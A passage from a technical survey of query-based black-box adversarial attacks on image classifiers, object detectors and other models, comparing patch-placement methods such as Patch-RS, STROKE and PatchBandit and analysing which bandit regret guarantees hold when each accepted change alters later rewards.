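Two years later, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, got better results from a single patch without learning a policy. Their attack, Patch-RS, starts with a patch of randomly coloured squares, a design inspired by Square Attack. At each step it either moves the patch to a nearby position or recolours a square within it, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. The moves get shorter and the recoloured squares smaller as the attack proceeds.

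Patch-RS pastes every candidate patch onto the clean image and compares its loss only with that of the best patch so far. It uses no other results from earlier moves, so none of its information goes out of date.

Alternating has the weakness shown in the two-by-two example. Patch-RS tests each new position with content tuned for the old one, so it may reject a position that would have been better with different content. Its random changes give it many more ways to escape a poor combination of position and content than the example allows, and the results suggest the problem is often manageable. With a 20-pixel patch and 10,000 queries, Patch-RS succeeded on 79.5% of images against ResNet-50, compared with 82.2% for an attack with full access to the classifier's gradients. The gap was wider on VGG16, where the rates were 87.8% and 98.3%.

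Croce and colleagues also ran PatchAttack with one patch of the same size.

| Attack, 20-pixel patch | VGG16 success | VGG16 mean queries | ResNet-50 success | ResNet-50 mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAttack | 46.1% | 6,085 | 49.0% | 5,722 |
| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 2,160 | 79.5% | 2,808 |

These means include failed attacks. PatchAttack does much worse here than in its own paper, partly because a single 20-pixel patch has less than half the area of one of the original 2% patches. PatchAttack is also limited to its prepared textures, while Patch-RS can colour each pixel freely, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of how each attack chooses a position.

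### STROKE: many small rectangles

In October 2026, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, replaced the single detailed patch with several thin rectangles, each of one colour. In their main 2% setting, a rectangle is 24 pixels long and 2 wide. The attack has two phases:

1. In the adding phase, it tries 25 rectangles with random positions, angles and colours, and keeps the best one. It repeats this until the rectangles cover enough of the image.
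2. In the refining phase, it removes one rectangle, tries 25 random replacements, and keeps a replacement only if it beats the rectangle it removed. It then moves on to the next rectangle.

STROKE changes position and colour together in each proposal, which avoids the problem with changing them one at a time. All 25 proposals start from the same image, so their results are directly comparable. The attack keeps no record of which regions worked earlier.

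Gupta and colleagues reran two other attacks on the same ResNet-50 images and hardware, with a limit of 10,000 queries. IMPACT evolves irregular patches made of several pieces.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries, failures counted as 10,000 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE uses slightly fewer queries than IMPACT on average because it fails on fewer images. Excluding failures, the means are about 646 queries for STROKE and 437 for IMPACT, though the two sets of solved images differ slightly. The difference in computing time is much larger.

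The area limits also differ. Patch-RS has a fixed area for every image, but STROKE stops adding rectangles when the *average* coverage over all images reaches 2%. An image leaves the search once the attack succeeds on it, but still counts towards that average. If the attack succeeded on half the images at 1% coverage, the others could reach 3% before it stopped adding rectangles. Some of STROKE's advantage may therefore come from covering a larger area of the difficult images.

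At the same setting, STROKE averaged 176 queries with 100% success against VGG16, and 1,131 queries with 95.2% success against the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Targeted attacks are harder, and STROKE reached the target on 43.0% of images against ResNet-50, below the 57.8% that IMPACT's own paper reports.

Much of the success of untargeted attacks appears to come from where the rectangles are placed. When the rectangles could only be white, STROKE still succeeded on 95.2% of images against ResNet-50. Refining earlier choices also seems to help. With 18-pixel rectangles and a 1% coverage threshold, it raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6%. However, the version without refining stopped once it had finished adding rectangles, so the full attack could also make more queries.

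### Thompson sampling when every trial restarts

Unlike the three attacks, Thompson sampling, a bandit method, keeps a running score for each position. It maintains a probability distribution for the value of each arm (here, a position), draws one value from each distribution, and plays the arm with the highest draw. An arm with little data has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high enough for it to be tried again.

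*On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the simplest version of the bandit formulation to attack classifiers of 3D point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points on its surface. The attack rotates the object until the classifier mislabels it. It divides the range of angles around each of three axes into four intervals, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 arms. Playing an arm means drawing a random rotation from its three intervals, and the reward is 1 if the classifier mislabels the rotated object and 0 otherwise.

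The distribution for each arm is a Beta distribution, which describes beliefs about an unknown probability. It starts out uniform, and after $s$ successes and $f$ failures it is

$$\text{Beta}(1 + s,\; 1 + f), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

An arm with eight successes and two failures has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. An arm with one success and one failure has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so the value drawn for it will sometimes be higher.

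This model assumes that each arm has a fixed probability of success. The assumption holds for a single object because the published algorithm applies every new rotation to the clean point cloud, just as BayesOpt and Bayes-Attack add every perturbation to the clean image.

The assumption is weaker across objects. The attack initializes the distributions once and keeps updating them from one object to the next, so each arm's probability becomes an average over objects. That average is stable if the objects come in random order, but repeated trials on the same object are not independent. Against the DG-CNN classifier, the attack succeeded on 79.6% of objects with one try. If tries were independent with that same success rate, two tries would succeed on 95.8% of objects, but the reported figure is 89.8%, evidently because some objects are harder to get misclassified than others. If the attack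 stops after each success, the hard objects also contribute more trials, which lowers the estimates.

The main experiment left little for the bandit method to improve. The attack fooled the PointNet classifier on 92.7% of objects with one try per object, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a random rotation, and on 98.3% with ten tries.

### PatchBandit: Thompson sampling while the patch changes

PatchBandit (June 2026) uses Thompson sampling to position a patch, but it attacks object detectors, not image classifiers. A detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. An attack succeeds if the detector misses an object. PatchBandit's strict success rate counts only misses on the plain patched image, without averaging over random changes of angle or lighting. Its success rates and query counts are therefore not comparable with those of the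 classifier attacks.

In each round, the attack chooses a position from a grid, uses NES to estimate how the patch's pixels should change, updates them and records a reward. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch.

The attack predicts the reward for each position with a linear model,

$$r = z_p^\top w + \text{noise},$$

where $z_p$ contains the features of position $p$ and $w$ contains unknown weights shared by all positions. Linear Thompson sampling in its standard form stores two totals after $n$ rounds,

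$$M_n = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top, \qquad b_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ and $r_i$ are the features and reward from round $i$, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. It then draws a set of weights and plays the position with the highest prediction:

$$\tilde w \sim \mathcal{N}\left(M_n^{-1} b_n,\; v^2 M_n^{-1}\right), \qquad p_{n+1} = \arg\max_p\; z_p^\top \tilde w.$$

The constant $v$ sets how much the draws vary. Suppose the only feature is the share of the patch that lies on the object. If the current estimate of its weight is 0.06 and the draw is 0.05, the model predicts a reward of 0.05 for a patch entirely on the object and 0.025 for a patch half on it, so the attack chooses the first. One result informs the predictions for every other position, which isn't possible with the 64 separate Beta distributions.

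PatchBandit takes its context from ground-truth boxes, which human annotators drew for the dataset. An outside attacker doesn't have these boxes, but could mark the object by eye or use the detector's own box for the clean image. Assuming access to them is therefore mild, although it gives PatchBandit information that placement methods without them lack.

### Where fixed rewards fail

The linear model treats the weights as constant, so every past reward counts equally in $M_n$ and $b_n$. But NES changes the patch's pixels after every round, which can change the value of a position. Features based on the object's box stay the same, so they can't capture that change.

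Enlarging the patch is a bigger disruption. The published patch areas match squares in a 416-pixel image, with median widths of 120 pixels for the detector YOLOv5 and 40 pixels for Faster R-CNN. If the attack starts at the same size on both detectors, the typical YOLOv5 patch at least tripled in width, so its early rewards came from a patch with at most a ninth of the final area.

To see the effect, suppose that 20 rounds with the small patch entirely on the object gave an average reward of 0.06. After the patch grows, the same placement gives −0.02. Ignoring the constant $\lambda$, the estimated weight after $m$ more such rounds is

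$$\frac{20 \times 0.06 - 0.02m}{20 + m},$$

which doesn't reach zero until $m$ = 60. The random draws would lead the attack to try other positions sooner, but they also vary less as data accumulate. $M_n$ keeps growing whether or not the old rewards still apply, so the model becomes more certain even when it is out of date.

Enlarging the patch can also distort the model's estimates even when the ranking of positions doesn't change. If a larger patch doubles every reward, a position tried only after the patch grows will look twice as good as an equally good one tried only before. Clearing the recorded rewards each time the patch grows would prevent this, but the model would then have to relearn which positions work well.

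The recorded reward is also the best of several samples from the round, which favours positions with variable results. Suppose samples at one position average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and samples at another average 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the samples are normally distributed, the best of four averages about 0.060 at the first position and 0.071 at the second. Preferring the second makes sense if the attack keeps the best sample, but the lucky result then stays in the record at full weight even after the patch has changed.

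These problems may matter less if the attacker mainly needs to learn that the patch should cover the object. Tests by Kimhi and colleagues suggest that this rule holds for different patches. But in that case, the attacker could adopt the rule at the start.

### What the ablation shows

An ablation replaced the contextual placer with ε-greedy placement without context, which usually picks the position with the best average reward so far but occasionally, with probability ε, picks one at random. This ε is not the perturbation limit. The table gives strict success rates, including those for two versions of the contextual attack with a fixed patch size.

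| Detector | Contextual sampling, growing patch | ε-greedy, no context | Contextual, fixed at 80 pixels | Contextual, fixed at 160 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 78.9% | 48.2% | 71.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 89.6% | 66.2% | 79.6% |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 61.3% | 36.0% | 55.4% |

Contextual sampling doesn't visibly improve attack success. The simpler ε-greedy method did slightly better on YOLOv5 and on YOLOS, a transformer-based detector, and the two were level on Faster R-CNN. These differences aren't good evidence that ε-greedy is better, though. If each method were tested on a separate random sample, a gap of 1.4 percentage points would need about 6,700 images per method to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. Patch size affects success far more than the placement method does.

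ε-greedy also learns from rewards, so the comparison doesn't show that such learning is useless. Testing that would require a placer that ignores rewards, such as one that picks positions at random. The comparison also doesn't measure the harm from outdated rewards, which would require running the same placer with and without forgetting. A growing patch may also hide differences between placers, since an attack that chooses a poor position can still succeed once the patch is larger. Better placement might then reduce the number of queries or the patch size without changing the success rate.

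PatchBandit's published query counts conflict, so they can't settle the question. For the same contextual attack on YOLOv5, the paper reports a median of 49 detector calls in one place and 1,079 queries in another. The two figures would agree if each call processed a batch of about 22 images, but results for a less visible variant of the attack make a fixed batch size unlikely. That variant's cost score is its median query count multiplied by the patch's share of the image. The score implies about 77 queries on YOLOv5, where the table lists 1,035, but 297 on YOLOS, which matches the table.

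The discrepancy remains unexplained. The 1,079 figure is safer to compare with a query budget. It also appears in a test of how long the attack waits before enlarging the patch, where a shorter wait cut the median from 1,079 to 529 queries and left the success rate almost unchanged, at 77.7%.

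## What bandit guarantees assume and which assumptions an attack breaks

Many bandit algorithms have a regret bound, which limits how much reward the learner can lose over $T$ rounds. Each bound holds only if the rewards behave as its model assumes. An attack violates most of these models' assumptions when it builds on earlier changes to the image.

### Many fixed arms or a few changing ones

An arm can be a complete perturbation δ of the clean image, as in BayesOpt and Bayes-Attack. A deterministic classifier then gives each arm a fixed, noise-free reward, but there are far too many arms to try them all. Even an attack that sets each of 147 blocks to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ has $2^{147}$ arms, or about $1.8 \times 10^{44}$.

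In *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2022) describe an attack that adds or removes links in a network of documents until the classifier mislabels one of them. Each arm is a complete set of link changes, relaxed to continuous values, so there are infinitely many arms. They point out that standard methods such as Thompson sampling can't handle an infinite set of arms, so they estimate a gradient instead.

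If an arm is instead a small change to the *current* image, as in CorrAttack, there are only 147 arms, but each accepted change can alter the reward of every arm.

### Two blocks with a quadratic loss

A small example shows how strong this dependence can be. Suppose an attacker can raise two blocks, A and B, one step at a time. After $a$ steps on A and $b$ steps on B, the margin loss is

$$L(a,b) = 0.20 - 0.12a - 0.05b + 0.02a^2 - 0.03b^2 + 0.05ab.$$

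The reward for a step is the fall in this loss.

| Steps so far | Margin loss | Reward for raising A | Reward for raising B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A once | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| B once | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The better second move depends on the first, because repeating either A or B is better than switching. An attacker with two steps who always takes the larger immediate reward raises A twice and ends at 0.04, so the attack fails. Raising B twice earns less at first but ends at −0.02, so the attack succeeds.

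If the attack rejects a step, $a$ and $b$ stay the same, and so does every reward. If an attack makes 150 queries and accepts 20 changes, its rewards therefore change only 20 times, and the attacker knows when. Between accepted changes, one query reveals an arm's exact reward, so repeating it reveals nothing new. Standard bandit algorithms repeat arms largely to average out noise, which a deterministic classifier doesn't have.

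### Stationary and adversarial rewards

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, describe UCB-1, a common algorithm for stationary rewards. It plays every arm once and then always plays the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar X_t(i) + B\sqrt{\frac{\xi \log t}{N_t(i)}}.$$

Here $\bar X_t(i)$ is the average reward of arm $i$ so far, $N_t(i)$ is the number of times the learner has played it, $B$ is the largest possible reward and $\xi$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for arms with few plays.

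The regret of UCB-1 grows only like $\log T$ if the best arm leads by a fixed margin. If the arms can be arbitrarily close, the best achievable rate is $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ arms. The rough reason is that each arm gets about $T/K$ plays in $T$ rounds, which leaves an error of about $\sqrt{K/T}$ in its average. The learner can easily miss a lead of that size, and missing it for $T$ rounds gives a regret of $T\sqrt{K/T} = \sqrt{KT}$.

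These rates depend on the reward distributions staying the same. Garivier and Moulines prove that any algorithm with logarithmic regret on stationary rewards can suffer regret of at least order $T/\log T$ when the distributions change abruptly. Such an algorithm rarely plays an arm that has done badly, so it may take a long time to discover that the arm has become the best.

Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandit problems, keeps a weight for each arm. It usually picks arms in proportion to their weights and sometimes picks one uniformly at random. After each round, it raises the weight of the arm it played according to the reward divided by the probability of playing that arm. Dividing by the probability compensates for playing some arms less often than others.

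Exp3 achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ only relative to the best *single* arm in hindsight. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, warn that this arm can earn less total reward than the best sequence of arms by an amount proportional to $T$. A single arm is a very weak benchmark for an attack on image blocks, because a successful attack usually has to change many blocks.

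### Limits on how much the rewards change

Besbes and colleagues compare the learner with an oracle that picks the best arm in every round. Low regret is then impossible without some limit on change, so they assume a variation budget $V$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left|\mu_{t+1}(k) - \mu_t(k)\right| \le V.$$

Here $\mu_t(k)$ is the mean reward of arm $k$ in round $t$. The rewards may drift slowly or jump, as long as the largest changes in each round add up to no more than $V$. The best achievable regret is then of order

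$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

up to a factor that grows slowly with the number of arms.

The proof divides time into batches of $\Delta$ rounds and picks a new best arm at random for each batch. The best arm leads by only $\sqrt{K/\Delta}$, which is too little for the learner to find it reliably before the next change, so the learner loses about $\sqrt{K\Delta}$ per batch and $T\sqrt{K/\Delta}$ in total. Shorter batches increase the total loss but use up the budget faster. The shortest batches the budget allows have length $K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives the rate above.

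Besbes and colleagues match this rate, apart from the slowly growing factor, with Rexp3, which restarts Exp3 from scratch at regular intervals. Garivier and Moulines study two less drastic methods for rewards that change abruptly at unknown times. Sliding-window UCB averages only the rewards from the last $\tau$ rounds. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of each past reward by $\gamma < 1$ every round, so its memory is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds.

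The bound for discounted UCB on the number of times the learner plays an inferior arm has two main terms. One is proportional to $T(1-\gamma)$ and comes from relearning what the algorithm has forgotten. The other is proportional to $\Upsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Upsilon$ is the number of changes, and comes from acting on outdated rewards. The terms balance when $1-\gamma = \sqrt{\Upsilon/T}$. For 20 accepted changes in 150 queries, this gives a memory of fewer than three rounds, which is far too short to compare 147 arms.

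Choosing a good restart schedule, window or discount requires a good idea of how much the rewards will change. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) compares sliding-window UCB with BOB, a method designed for an unknown variation budget. In a simulation where the variation grew as $T^{1/3}$, BOB had much lower regret.

An image attack breaks a more basic assumption of variation-budget models, that the sequence of mean rewards doesn't depend on which arms the learner plays. In the two-block example, raising B once changes the reward for A by 0.05 and the reward for B by 0.06, which uses 0.06 of the budget, while raising A once uses 0.05. The attacker therefore can't fix $V$ in advance without limiting its own moves. Twenty accepted changes worth 0.06 each would use 1.2, but the bounds of Besbes and colleagues require $V \le T/K$, which is about 1.02 for 147 arms and 150 rounds.

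### 147 arms and 150 queries

These numbers are realistic for CorrAttack-Flip's untargeted attacks. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no learner's regret can exceed $T$. The table compares this maximum with the two rates, taking $V = 1$ and leaving out constants.

| Rounds $T$ | Largest possible regret | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 148 | 149 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 383 | 528 |
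| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,212 | 2,450 |

At 150 rounds, neither rate guarantees anything. The constants make matters worse. Garivier and Moulines quote an explicit bound for EXP3.S, a version of Exp3 for changing rewards:

$$2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{KT\left(\Upsilon\log(KT) + e\right)}.$$

With a single change in 150 rounds, this comes to about 1,390, or nine times the largest possible regret.

For 147 arms, 150 rounds and $V = 1$, the published theoretical settings for Rexp3 are a restart every 255 rounds and random exploration 100% of the time. The algorithm would therefore never restart, and it would choose every block uniformly at random.

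A learner with 147 unrelated arms and 150 queries can try each arm about once, which leaves almost no queries for using the results. An attack that does better than random choice from the start must therefore rely on structure that is not in these models, such as neighbouring blocks having similar rewards. Random choice can also work well by itself if many blocks are useful.

### Similar arms with drifting rewards

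Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, combine changing rewards with similarity between arms. Their reward function $f_t$ starts as a random draw from a Gaussian process and then evolves as

$$f_{t+1} = \sqrt{1-\kappa}\,f_t + \sqrt{\kappa}\,g_{t+1},$$

where $g_{t+1}$ is a fresh, independent draw from the same process and $\kappa$ is the drift rate. Rewards $j$ rounds apart have a correlation of $(1-\kappa)^{j/2}$. With $\kappa = 0.01$, that is about 0.78 after 50 rounds and 0.47 after 150. Their main algorithm, TV-GP-UCB, reduces the influence of old observations by exactly this factor, while a simpler version restarts at fixed intervals.

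Under mild smoothness conditions, no algorithm can have regret below order $T\kappa$, even if it sees the rewards of all arms in every round. For one common kernel, TV-GP-UCB achieves regret of order $\max\{\sqrt{T},\, T\kappa^{1/6}\}$, ignoring logarithms. With $T = 150$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, the lower bound's rate is 1.5, while the rate for TV-GP-UCB is about 70. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) improves the dependence on $\kappa$ within the same model, using an exploration bonus that doesn't have to grow over time.

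Experiments by Bogunovic and colleagues suggest that similarity between arms can matter as much as forgetting. In one experiment, the learner chose one of 46 temperature sensors every ten minutes and tried to pick the warmest. A Gaussian process method without forgetting did well at first but ended up barely better than random choice. Rexp3, which forgets but treats the sensors as unrelated, did about as well as that method. TV-GP-UCB, which forgets and also uses the similarity between sensors, did best.

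Forgetting made less difference in a second experiment, where the learner had only 84 rounds to look for the fastest-moving traffic among 50 road sensors. On some days the method without forgetting did about as well as TV-GP-UCB, and Bogunovic and colleagues attribute this partly to the short run. An attack that succeeds within 100 queries might also gain little from forgetting, unless the changes it accepts alter its rewards much faster than traffic speeds changed in the experiment.

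They also tested wrong estimates of the drift rate. Overestimating it raised regret slowly, while underestimating it by a lot raised regret rapidly. If this carries over to image attacks, an attacker who is unsure how quickly old rewards go out of date should forget them a little too fast.

Rewards in the model change for a different reason than rewards in an attack. The model's rewards drift at the same rate whatever the learner does, whereas an attack's rewards stay fixed until a move is accepted. An attacker could partly correct for this by measuring time in accepted changes instead of queries. The model would still not capture that a change affects nearby blocks most and may use up the changed block completely. GRAPE's distance-based kernel doesn't require time to be measured in accepted changes.

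### Arms that wear out

*Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) studies arms whose expected rewards decay each time the learner plays them. Such decay is a better model than random drift for a block that reaches the perturbation limit. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) argues that learning in this setting is no harder than with stationary rewards.

Part of the reason is that a learner who knows the rewards has a simple best strategy. When each arm's reward depends only on its own past plays and never rises, always playing the arm with the highest current reward collects the largest rewards available. The two-block example breaks both conditions, because raising B lowers the reward for A from 0.10 to 0.05 and raises the reward for B itself from 0.08 to 0.14.

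The speed of the decay also matters. *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (2022) shows that decay adds at most $\sqrt{T}$ to the regret if an arm's reward falls by no more than $T^{-3/2}$ per round. For $T = 150$, that limit is about 0.0005. The reward for the block over the dog's head falls far faster, from 0.12 to zero after one play.

Always choosing the arm with the highest current reward can fail even when rewards never increase. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) combines a rested arm, whose reward decays only when the learner plays it, with a restless arm, whose reward decays over time whether or not the learner plays it. Suppose the rested arm gives 0.6 for each of its first two plays, the restless arm gives 0.5 in each of the first two rounds, and both give nothing after that. Over four rounds, a greedy learner uses up the rested arm first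 and collects 1.2 in total. A learner that plays the restless arm for two rounds and then the rested arm collects 2.2.

The paper proves that for any learner there is a problem of this mixed kind on which the learner incurs regret, even without noise. In an attack, an accepted change can likewise remove an opportunity elsewhere in the image, but when this happens depends on the attacker's moves.

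### Rewards that react to past choices

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that ordinary regret is the wrong measure when rewards depend on the learner's past actions. Suppose changing one block would lower the margin loss by 0.02 at any point in a 150-query attack, but the attack never tries it. Ordinary regret counts a reward of 0.02 for this arm in each of the 150 rounds, for a total of 3.0. But an attacker who played it every round would have gained 0.02 only once. The total is also impossible because a margin loss computed from probabilities can't fall by more than 2.

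Their alternative is policy regret. Let $r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ be the reward in round $t$ after the choices $a_1$ to $a_t$. The policy regret is

$$\max_i\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(i, \dots, i)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)\right].$$

The benchmark is now what arm $i$ would have earned if the learner had played it from the start and the environment had reacted to those plays. For the neglected block, this benchmark is 0.02.

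Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$ if the environment's memory is unlimited. For example, an environment could give high rewards forever only if the learner's first choice was right, so a learner that chose wrong could never recover. Learning becomes possible if the memory is limited to at most $m$ rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes the method, which groups rounds into batches longer than $m$ so that the learner can repeat one choice for a whole batch and see how the environment responds to it.

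The current image in an attack records every accepted change, so the attack's memory has no fixed limit. Repeating an arm doesn't help either, because flipping a block a second time undoes the first flip. However, the impossibility result is less of a problem than it sounds, because a fixed classifier has no memory of its own and the attacker can return to the clean image at any time. A bad first move uses up queries but can be undone.

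Policy regret still compares the attack with repeating a single arm. Changing the same block over and over is a poor attack, so even zero policy regret would be a weak guarantee. A useful benchmark would have to be a sequence of different changes.

### The attack as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes such sequences using states, the actions available in each state, and rules for the reward and next state that follow each action. In an attack, the state is the current image, plus the number of queries left if the budget is limited. The action is the next change to the image. The next state contains the changed image, or the current one if the change is rejected.

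Let $W_n(x)$ be the largest total reward the attacker can still earn from image $x$ with $n$ moves left. It satisfies

$$W_n(x) = \max_a \left[r(x,a) + W_{n-1}(x_a)\right], \qquad W_0(x) = 0,$$

where $r(x,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ and $x_a$ is the image that follows. In the two-block example with two moves left, starting with A is worth 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 and starting with B is worth 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.22. The equation therefore picks B, although A has the higher immediate reward.

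This description is better when changes interact strongly enough that an early move affects which later moves are worthwhile. It also covers moves that raise the loss for a while before lowering it, which an attack that accepts only improvements can never make. If changes hardly affect each other, the future term is about the same for every action, except that the arm just used is no longer available. A bandit method that accounts only for the next reward is then a good approximation.

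Learning the values $W_n$ is much harder than learning 147 rewards. With two values per block there are $2^{147}$ possible images, and an attack limited to 10,000 queries can test only a tiny fraction of them, so the attacker would need a model that generalises across images. PatchAttack avoids part of this difficulty because all of an agent's trials start from the same image.

Even this description adds a restriction the attacker doesn't face. A robot in a maze must pass through the squares between it and the exit, but an attacker can submit any image within the perturbation limit at any time. In the two-block example, submitting the image with B raised twice succeeds in a single query. The attacker knows which image each move produces, and only the loss is unknown. The underlying problem is therefore to find one point where a fixed function falls below zero.

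### Low regret and early success

Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall in every round, but an untargeted attack ends with its first wrong label, so an attack with lower regret can still fail. Suppose a negative margin loss means the image is misclassified, the lowest loss within the perturbation limit is −0.02, and each round's regret is the submitted image's loss minus that value. One attack submits an image with a loss of 0.01 for all 150 queries. Its regret is 150 × 0.03 = 4.5, and it never succeeds. Another submits 20 images with a loss of 0.32 before finding the best one. Its regret is 20 × 0.34 = 6.8, and it succeeds at query 21.

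If the reward is the fall in loss after each move, the total is a poor measure for a different reason. The intermediate values cancel, so over a whole attack the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[L(x_t) - L(x_{t+1})\right] = L(x_1) - L(x_{T+1}).$$

The total reward depends only on the first and last images, so an attack that succeeds after 20 queries can have exactly the same total as one that succeeds after 2,000.

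A strong enough regret bound does guarantee that an attack eventually succeeds. If the regret over $T$ rounds is at most $R$, then at least one submitted image has a loss within $R/T$ of the lowest loss, because the smallest gap can't exceed the average gap. If the lowest margin loss is −0.5, the attack must have succeeded by the time $R/T$ falls below 0.5. This argument requires regret to be measured against the best complete perturbation, and $R/T$ to become small enough within the query budget.

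### A regret bound for attacks on segmentation models

Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, give a bound of this kind. A segmentation model labels every pixel separately, and the attacker wants to make as many of those labels wrong as possible. In each round, their projected bandit attack draws a random direction $u$ of length one, makes two queries and updates the perturbation:

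$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\left(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{N}{2h}\left[L(\delta + hu) - L(\delta - hu)\right]u\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels, $h$ is the distance to each probe, $\alpha$ is the step size and $L$ is a loss that the attack tries to increase. This is essentially an NES step with a single pair of probes. Unlike the Bandits attack, it keeps no separate gradient estimate, so it carries only the current perturbation from one step to the next.

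An arm here is a complete perturbation of the same clean image, so the rewards are stationary. The bound rests on two other assumptions. The loss must be Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most a constant $C$ per unit of distance, and it must be convex, like a bowl. Under these assumptions, Qu and colleagues state that the regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$N^{3/2}\,C\,\sqrt{T}.$$

Divided by $T$, this goes to zero, and they conclude that the attack is asymptotically optimal.

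The theorem as printed doesn't support this conclusion. It defines regret as the loss the attack achieved minus the largest loss it could have achieved. That difference can't be positive, so the bound holds even for an attack that submits the clean image every time. If the subtraction is reversed to correct this, the standard proof for gradient ascent requires a *concave* (dome-shaped) loss.

An attack that moves uphill can get stuck at a local maximum when the loss is convex. Suppose the attack changes a single pixel value by δ, where δ is between −1 and 1, and the loss is the convex, Lipschitz function $L(\delta) = \max(-\delta,\ 3\delta - 1)$. At δ = 0 the loss increases to the left, so an attack with small probes and steps moves to δ = −1, where the loss is 1, and stays there. The maximum is 2, at δ = 1. The attack then falls short of the maximum by 1 in every round, so its regret grows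 in proportion to $T$.

A neural network's loss is generally neither convex nor concave in the perturbation. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that non-convex functions are generally hard to optimise and say they follow earlier work in assuming convexity. If the loss were concave, every local maximum would be global, so small uphill steps could not get trapped at a worse point. Without concavity, the proof does not guarantee that the attack approaches the best perturbation, however many queries it makes.

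Even if the loss had the shape the theorem assumes, the regret bound would be too large to be useful here. Qu and colleagues resized one of their datasets, photographs of city streets, to 1,024 × 512 pixels, so $N$ = 524,288. With their default of 15,000 rounds, or 30,000 queries, the bound allows an average regret of about 3.1 million × $C$ per round. Under their ℓ2 limit of 10, any two allowed perturbations are at most 20 apart, so the Lipschitz assumption alone limits the regret to $20C$ per round. The theorem gives a smaller bound than this only after about $3.6 \times 10^{14}$ rounds.

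The theorem also sets the probe distance, $h = N^{3/2}/(6\sqrt{T})$, which is about 517,000 here. An all-black and an all-white image of this size are only about 1,250 apart. The probes would therefore lie far outside the range of valid images, so any practical attack has to use a much smaller $h$.

Wang and colleagues' attack on document networks has the same weaknesses. They prove regret of order $\sqrt{N}\,T^{3/4}$ for convex losses, where $N$ is now the number of documents, but note that the loss is often non-convex. They also claim a convergence rate of $T^{-3/4}$, faster than ZOO's $T^{-1/2}$. However, dividing their regret bound by $T$ gives a rate of $T^{-1/4}$, which is slower than both.

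The paper's smallest document network has 2,708 documents, and the default budget is 50 queries, so the rate in the regret bound is about 980. If the loss is computed from probabilities, it can vary by at most 2, so the regret over 50 queries can't exceed 100. The regret bound therefore can't explain why the attack, with 50 queries, reached success rates above 80% on document networks, compared with at most 80% for the best competing method.

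## Random and greedy search without a learned reward model

An attack can propose a change, query the classifier with the result and keep the change only if the loss falls, without predicting which change will help next. It compares each new loss with the current image's loss, so an outdated reward can't make it keep a harmful change. Proposals must still lower the loss often enough for the attack to stay within its query budget, and SimBA, Square Attack, SignHunter and the Parsimonious attack each rely on a different assumption to achieve this.

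### SimBA: each direction once

The attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* starts with a list of perpendicular directions of length one. A direction can be a single pixel value or a low-frequency wave that spreads over the whole image. SimBA then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random direction and cross it off the list.
2. Submit the image with a step of 0.2 along that direction.
3. If the true class's probability falls, keep the step. Otherwise, try a step the opposite way.
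4. If neither step helps, leave the image unchanged.

SimBA assumes that the loss is nearly linear over one step, so either adding or subtracting the step should lower the true class's probability. On ResNet-50, one of the two did so for 73% of the single-value directions and 98% of the waves.

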